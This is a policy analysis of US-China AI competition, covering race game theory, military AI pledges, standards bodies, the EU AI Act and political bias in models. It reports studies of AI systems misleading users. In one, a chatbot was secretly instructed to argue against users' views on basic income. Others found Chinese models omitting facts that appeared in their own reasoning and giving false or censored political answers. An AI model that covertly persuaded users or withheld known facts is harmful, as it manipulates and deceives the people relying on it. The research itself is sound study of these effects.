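The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it gained little political influence from them. It was reluctant to use them, and everyone would have known if it had. Moonshot took only about six months to match Mythos Preview. Even with so short a lead, an intelligence agency could use a better hacking tool every day, because governments break into one another's computers constantly and in secret. The nuclear case is therefore a better guide to how much a government can get by threatening a rival than to how much it can learn by spying on one.

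### How belief in an advantage affects conduct

A government may take risks because it expects a large advantage, even if that advantage turns out to be small. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first received intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

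Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those more worried about safety were more willing to accept a smaller lead in return for an understanding with China. This is only suggestive evidence that believing in the advantage led participants to favour aggressive responses, because people who already distrust China may be more likely both to hold that belief and to favour such responses. A better test would brief randomly chosen groups that the advantage was large and the others that it was small.

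*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also written for RAND, models the reasoning behind a race as a mathematical game. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B from using AGI later. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which represents dangers such as war, misuse or losing control of the AI. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half.

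Each country's average payoff is then:

| | Rival keeps normal pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country keeps normal pace** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. Both countries will therefore accelerate if

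(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 60, or 12, and the outcome depends on whether the cost is above or below 12.

| What the two countries do | Country's payoff if c = 5 | Country's payoff if c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep normal pace | 70 | 70 |
| Only this country accelerates | 77 | 62 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

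With a cost of 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (77 against 70) or accelerates (65 against 53). Both therefore accelerate and get 65, although each would have got 70 if both had held back.

If the loss is 20, the two countries face a coordination game. A country that trusts its rival to hold back does best by holding back too. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it still does better to accelerate, because it will suffer the loss either way. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on whether the countries trust each other.

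Governments need a realistic estimate of the first-mover advantage, which is A − B in the model. If B is 90 instead of 40, because a follower can copy or buy almost everything, the left side falls from 12 to 2. Even with a cost of 5, a race then no longer makes sense unless a country expects its rival to race. Leaders who overestimate the advantage could therefore start a race they would have avoided with better information.

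Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, where AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, both can hold back as long as

((1 − p) ÷ p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

C is what a country earns in each round from ordinary AI if both keep to a normal pace, and F is what it earns by accelerating alone. In the example with a cost of 5, the middle part is 12 − 5, or 7. C then has to exceed F by only about 0.8 if p is 0.9, but by 7 if p is 0.5. Restraint therefore becomes harder as countries come to believe that AGI is close. It may be hard anyway, because a company that develops AI faster usually earns more from it, which would make F larger than C. The countries can overcome this problem if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other does, but then each has to be able to detect cheating.

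Abraham and colleagues acknowledge several limits of their model. It treats the two countries as equals, although the United States has far more AI compute. It also assumes that they agree on the size of every benefit and risk, and that the danger does not grow when the second country accelerates too.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds the option of sabotage and reaches a more pessimistic result. In the simplest version of the game, cooperation would bring both countries the most growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other. The possibility of "wonder weapons" or a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. Shared dangers that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

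### Two replies to the case for racing

In 2024 Congress's advisory commission on China, the USCC, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Katzke and Futerman reply that the assumptions behind a race for superintelligence also make such a race extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give the first country to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments know this and act rationally to survive. The argument then has three steps:

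- **War.** If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear deterrent useless, it might attack the data centres first. If it could steal the results instead, it might not need to attack, but the United States would lose its lead.
- **Loss of control.** A system powerful enough to defeat any army would also be a threat to its makers if they lost control of it. A race leaves less time to prevent that.
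- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions, including the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other will, the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In RAND's terms, anyone who claims that A − B is enormous must accept that c is enormous too. That is a strong reply to people who stress only the prize, but it does not establish that c exceeds the gain from racing.

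One of their examples shows how much the decision to build superintelligence depends on trust. Suppose the United States thinks that building it carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad as that disaster. It will choose to build. If inspections could cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent, it would do better to hold back.

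A superintelligence project may not be as easy for inspectors to tell apart from civilian AI as Katzke and Futerman argue. Mythos Preview's hacking skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, which commercial models also need. Their case also depends on a sudden leap in military power. They accept that rivals could keep up if progress is gradual, and progress in hacking has so far looked more gradual than sudden. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) consider whether AGI would transform the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction.

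*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing for advanced AI without trying either to win the race or to slow it. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against its rivals' military uses of AI. The paper draws on the Cold War, when both superpowers became less afraid of a surprise attack partly because they had put missiles on submarines that an enemy could not reliably destroy.

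In the RAND game, this strategy would work mainly by raising B, the payoff for coming second. If good defences raised B from 40 to 80, the left side of the condition would fall from 12 to 4, below a cost of 5, and restraint would become stable without a treaty. Fixing software flaws early and replacing weak cryptography are modest steps towards such defences. A country can begin alone, but the strategy helps only if defences against the most advanced AI are possible, and China might see some defences as preparations for an attack.

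### What is public and what is secret

There is fairly good public evidence on how quickly Chinese models catch up at hacking, because AISI and CAISI publish their tests and anyone can download the leading Chinese models. The evidence on how many flaws defenders find is also good, although most of the figures on Mythos come from Anthropic and its partners. But the simulated networks in AISI's tests have no human defenders, so these results do not show how well a model would do against a well-protected military target.

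Almost everything about military and intelligence use is secret. No government has published which flaws it keeps for its own use, what it has learned from them, or whether it can exploit the cryptographic weaknesses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put part of its evidence on Chinese AI models in a classified annex. Even the public statements of early December were partly meant to calm people. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the AI companies and the US government coordinated them after a week of conflicting warnings.

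Defensive gains are much easier to see than offensive ones, because companies have a reason to announce the flaws they fix and intelligence agencies have a reason to hide the ones they use. Britain kept its wartime reading of German ciphers largely secret until the 1970s, so for almost 30 years most histories of the war left out one of its largest intelligence gains. The absence of any known American gain from Mythos is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Chinese intelligence agencies may also have models or methods that outsiders have never tested, so the American lead could be smaller than it looks.

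## Rules, standards and the values in models

Governments publish the rules they write and sign, so it is easier to see who has followed whom than to see what intelligence agencies, which work in secret, have gained from AI. A country could influence norms through its rules or through the values in the models it exports. Signatures and downloads are weak evidence of such influence. A rule has influence if other governments or companies change what they do because of it. Moving first contributes to that influence only if the same rule would have had less influence if proposed later.

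### China's early rules

China regulated AI before the United States. Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, a report by an American advocacy group, lists Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023), and calls the United States "clearly behind". The rules let users switch off personalised recommendations and make companies label realistic synthetic media. A company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must register it and complete a security assessment before releasing it.

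The most distinctive part of China's rules is political. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, explain that the 2023 rules require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system. CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, describes how models are tested in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). The developer submits 2,000 questions, and the model must handle at least 90 percent of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions. By November 2025, 611 services had completed registration.

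These rules probably changed conduct inside China. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model Pan and Xu tested that came out before the 2023 rules took effect, refused 10 percent of their political questions in Chinese. The three later Chinese models refused between 32 and 60 percent. But the comparison rests on only one early model, and Pan and Xu warn that their study cannot establish the cause.

Examples of governments copying China are much harder to find. The European Union's rule that the largest online platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling resembles the Chinese right to switch off recommendations, but the resemblance cannot be due to Chinese influence. The European Commission proposed the rule in December 2020, eight months before China published its draft, although China's rule took effect sooner. There is no well-documented case of another government adopting China's political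 tests for models.

### Declarations on military AI and nuclear weapons

In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Under the declaration, governments should test military AI thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the most serious uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Almost 60 countries, most of them American allies and partners, had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not. Much of the text restates existing Pentagon policies, so it probably changed American conduct very little. Because the declaration involves no inspections, outsiders cannot easily tell whether other countries have changed how they use military AI.

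The United States has since become less interested in such texts. In February 2026 Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain had signed the summit's principles, and that the United States and China had both declined.

The promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons has spread furthest. Britain made it in June 2022, and the United States and France joined it in a similar commitment that August. GZERO Media (2024) reports that 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul in September 2024 adopted a non-binding text containing the promise, but China did not. Two months later, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Russia, India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

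The joint US-China statement does not seem to have stopped either country from doing anything. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said it did not arise from a fear that either was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The statement's main value may have been reassurance. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that serious defence officials in each capital had suspected the other country of putting AI on or near "the button". A government that believes this might shorten its own decision times, so correcting the belief could make both countries safer, whichever of them had suggested the wording.

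Trump and Xi extended the promise to other weapons when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, but its scope is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the Treasury secretary as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The broader wording might rule out existing missile defences that can fire automatically, while the narrower wording might rule out nothing that either country does today. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

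Two months earlier, the countries had agreed to hold regular talks on AI risks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Governments could record whether they used the channel in a crisis and how quickly the other side replied, which would give researchers something to measure.

### Two UN resolutions and a new organisation in Shanghai

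The United States also moved first at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. In July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote, although people often describe them as rivals. Neither is binding and neither covers military AI. The United States gained no obvious benefit from moving four months earlier, because countries could support both texts without giving anything up.

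China has since tried to create a more lasting institution. In July 2025, three days after the US AI Action Plan came out, Premier Li Qiang presented a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). A year later, 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University (2026) lists seven more that signed on 31 July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania.

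The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had proposed in 2023. He also said that governing the technology could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, which is an argument for wide membership more than for Chinese leadership.

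WAICO had 38 founding members by November 2026, about a fifth of the UN's membership. China was the first to ratify the agreement, and the organisation was still preparing to become fully operational, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). It has therefore had little chance to change anyone's conduct. If it succeeds, China could have a first-mover advantage as its host, because members that have posted diplomats to Shanghai and trained officials in its programmes would find it harder to switch to another body. But countries can belong to several organisations at once, so a later American or UN body could still attract the same members.

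### How technical standards are made

A technical standard is a published specification that companies can choose to follow, such as the size of a shipping container or a procedure for assessing the risks of an AI system. ISO and IEC, the two main international bodies for AI standards, develop them in a joint committee called SC 42. The members of both bodies are national standards organisations.

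A project begins when a member submits a proposal, often including a first draft and naming someone to lead the work. It goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating countries voting are in favour and at least five promise to supply experts. The experts then write a series of drafts, and national organisations comment on them. The near-final draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries voting are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process often takes about three years.

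The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, gives companies a more direct role by letting them join as members and submit proposals themselves. A purely technical standard can pass without a formal vote if nobody objects during a four-week comment period. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition. Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, so a company that shapes a standard may find it easier to sell there.

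A company that proposes a standard early can gain in several ways. Its draft becomes the starting point, so others have to argue for each change. If the final text resembles its existing product, it can start selling while its rivals redesign theirs. It may also own patents that everyone who follows the standard needs, which it has to license on reasonable terms but can still collect fees for. A voluntary standard can also become law, because World Trade Organization rules require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

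An early proposal can also fail. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners asked ITU to develop "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Western governments and the engineers who maintain the existing protocols objected, partly because they feared it would give states more control, and ITU did not adopt it. The gains are probably smaller in AI than in mobile networks. A phone has to use the same radio signals as the network, but two AI models can work well without sharing any design, and a standard for managing risk contains few valuable patents.

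The number of standards a country proposes is a poor measure of its influence. Researchers could instead compare each first draft with the published standard, count the products that follow it, and check whose designs had to change.

### The EU's AI Act as a test

The European Union is behind both the United States and China in frontier models, so its AI Act tests whether moving first in law brings influence on its own. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024, before any other major economy had passed such a broad AI law. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring. For "high-risk" uses, such as screening applicants for jobs or loans, providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

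The EU's AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and to those whose systems run elsewhere but produce output for use in the EU. Fines can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the wider pattern the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it will follow them worldwide if that costs less than making a separate version for Europe. The company's home government may then adopt similar rules, since its exporters already comply. The effect depends on a large market and on products that are hard to split into regional versions.

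European rules can affect AI users elsewhere, but only to a limited extent. A developer usually trains one frontier model for all its customers, so safety testing done for Europe also covers users in Brazil. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but they were already doing much of the testing it describes, and Meta refused to sign. Companies can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when it did not license the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 to companies based in the EU.

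The Act's clearest influence is on other countries' legislation. In December 2024, South Korea's parliament passed a law with duties for "high-impact" AI, a category much like the EU's high-risk one, and Brazil's Senate approved a bill that also sorts AI systems by risk. Both resemble the Act in structure and came after it, so European influence is likely. But South Korea copied selectively, setting a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a large company.

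The EU then postponed its own duties for high-risk AI. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July moved them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to *The National Law Review*. European standards bodies had not finished the specifications companies would use to show compliance, and many businesses had complained about the cost. South Korea's law, which followed the EU's, took effect in January 2026, almost two years before the EU's high-risk duties were due to begin.

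So far, the EU has influenced the wording of other countries' laws on high-risk AI more than what companies do. It would probably have had much of that influence even if it had legislated in 2027 instead of 2024, because it has about 450 million consumers. Moving early meant that the Commission's proposal, published 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, had no specific duties for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them during the negotiations. A country that waited could write its law with such models in mind and copy the parts of the European law that had worked.

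### How models answer political questions

A government can also try to spread its values through the models its companies export. This requires models that give politically distinctive answers, and Chinese models do. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, each 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 percent of the time, while the five American models refused less than 3 percent of the time. Some answers were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

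General caution does not explain the pattern, because the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* by giving models the same political request set in China, in a foreign country or in a fictional one. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version about China. They also tended to refuse requests to help organise people, even for a peaceful rally in support of the government. This matches earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors were more concerned with collective action than with criticism.

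A model can withhold information even if it rarely refuses to answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found that DeepSeek blocked only 12 of 646 sensitive topics outright. More often it answered but left out facts that had appeared in its step-by-step reasoning.

Chinese models' answers depend heavily on the language of the question. CAISI counted how often Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and measured how often material about China displaced the answer. The CEIAS figures below cover the ten most affected topics.

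| Model | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | 26% | CAISI |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | CEIAS |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | CEIAS |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | CEIAS |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | CEIAS |

CEIAS's result is striking because the questions were about other countries. Asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 soon turned to China's peaceful development under the Communist Party. The problem was most common on topics like this one. Across all 40 topics, including food and geography, it appeared in about 10 percent of the English answers. CEIAS used Claude, an American model, to score the answers, asked each question only once, and reached the models through OpenRouter, where hosts may add their own instructions.

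These differences limit how far Chinese values spread. Kimi K2 Thinking repeated very few Party talking points in Spanish or Arabic, two of the languages that matter most for exports to developing countries. But some of the censorship is in the weights, not just in the Chinese company's own service. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that DeepSeek-R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models distilled from it. Anyone with the weights can try to remove the censorship, as the American company Perplexity did in 2025 when it released a retrained version of R1.

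American models also have political leanings. In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model questions from international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people around the world. By default, the model's answers were closest to the opinions of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating a question into another language did not reliably bring the answer closer to the views of that language's speakers.

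American models can also pick up Chinese government views. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how OpenAI and Anthropic models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to the Chinese government in 84 percent of pairs for GPT-4o and 88 percent for Claude Opus. The training data is a likely cause. In a large public collection of Chinese web text, 1.6 percent of documents shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia.

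Waight and colleagues tested this explanation by training an open model, Llama 2, on more Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 percent of the time. Other Chinese text had a weaker effect. They also found that GPT and Claude models tended to favour governments more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Even a government without a frontier developer can therefore influence foreign models by filling the web with free text in its own language. The first mover in AI may have less control over the values in its models than it expects.

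### One open conversation and eight weeks of covert argument

A slanted answer has a political effect only if it changes what someone thinks or does. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot built for the study. For the next eight weeks, some used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used a normal chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

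The open conversation moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by one point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on that question may have been zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations and the open effect was 0.36.

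Part of the reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of participants in the covert group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even among people who did encounter the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument, and in conversations where basic income came up, the covert chatbot typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 for the open one.

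Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that steered its users on a government's behalf could therefore lose some of them, particularly if switching is easy.

The researchers measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation, so some of it may have faded. In a separate test with a chatbot that praised social media, about 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. People also rarely choose to have such conversations. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting.

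The covert result could underestimate what a determined government might achieve. Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to be restrained, gave it only eight weeks, and did not train the model itself to persuade. But they also chose a subject on which few people have firm views. If 5 percent of a country's adults used a foreign chatbot and covert argument moved their opinions by one point, national opinion would move by 0.05 points. Even if every user had an open conversation that moved their opinion by 21 points, the national shift would be about one point.

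### How to test whether norms have spread

Tests of political answers measure what a model writes, not how many people read it, believe it or act on it. The persuasion experiment measures opinion, but only on one American policy and with a chatbot instructed to argue. A norm is a shared view of what is acceptable, such as whether a government may block foreign news sites. For a norm to spread from one country to another, many people or officials have to accept it, keep it after the original message stops, and behave differently. Neither kind of study follows that whole process or compares early with late arrival.

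A longer field experiment could test whether a Chinese model's political answers change its users' attitudes. Researchers would choose a country where few people yet use chatbots and recruit volunteers in many similar towns. Volunteers in some towns would get free access to a Chinese model, and those in others to an equally capable American one. A third group of towns would get the same Chinese model, retrained to answer political questions openly. If attitudes changed with the original Chinese model but not with the retrained version, the original's political answers would be the likely cause.

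In the surveys, researchers would ask about particular norms without mentioning chatbots. They could ask, for instance, whether foreign criticism of a country's human rights record is interference in its affairs, a common theme in the answers CEIAS collected. They would also record behaviour, such as which newspapers people chose when offered a free subscription, and survey neighbours who had no access to the chatbots, because a norm that has really spread should reach them too.

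After two years, everyone would get access to all the models. If the towns still differed three years later according to which model had arrived first, that would be direct evidence of a normative first-mover advantage.

The experiment would have to be large. In the study by Velez and colleagues, the covert effect was about 1.9 times its standard error. Researchers usually aim for 2.8 times, which gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect. Reaching that would take about 2.2 times as many people ((2.8 ÷ 1.9)²) for each comparison between two groups, or about 5,600 instead of the 2,566 who completed the final survey. Assigning whole towns instead of individuals would raise the number further, because people in the same town tend to think alike.

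Effects on government conduct need a separate test. Researchers could track which websites a country blocks and which laws it applies to online speech for several years before and after its ministries adopt a Chinese or American system. They could then compare the country with similar ones that adopted a system later. They would have to exclude cases where the government had already planned to change its blocking or speech laws, since a government that wants more censorship may choose a Chinese supplier for that reason.
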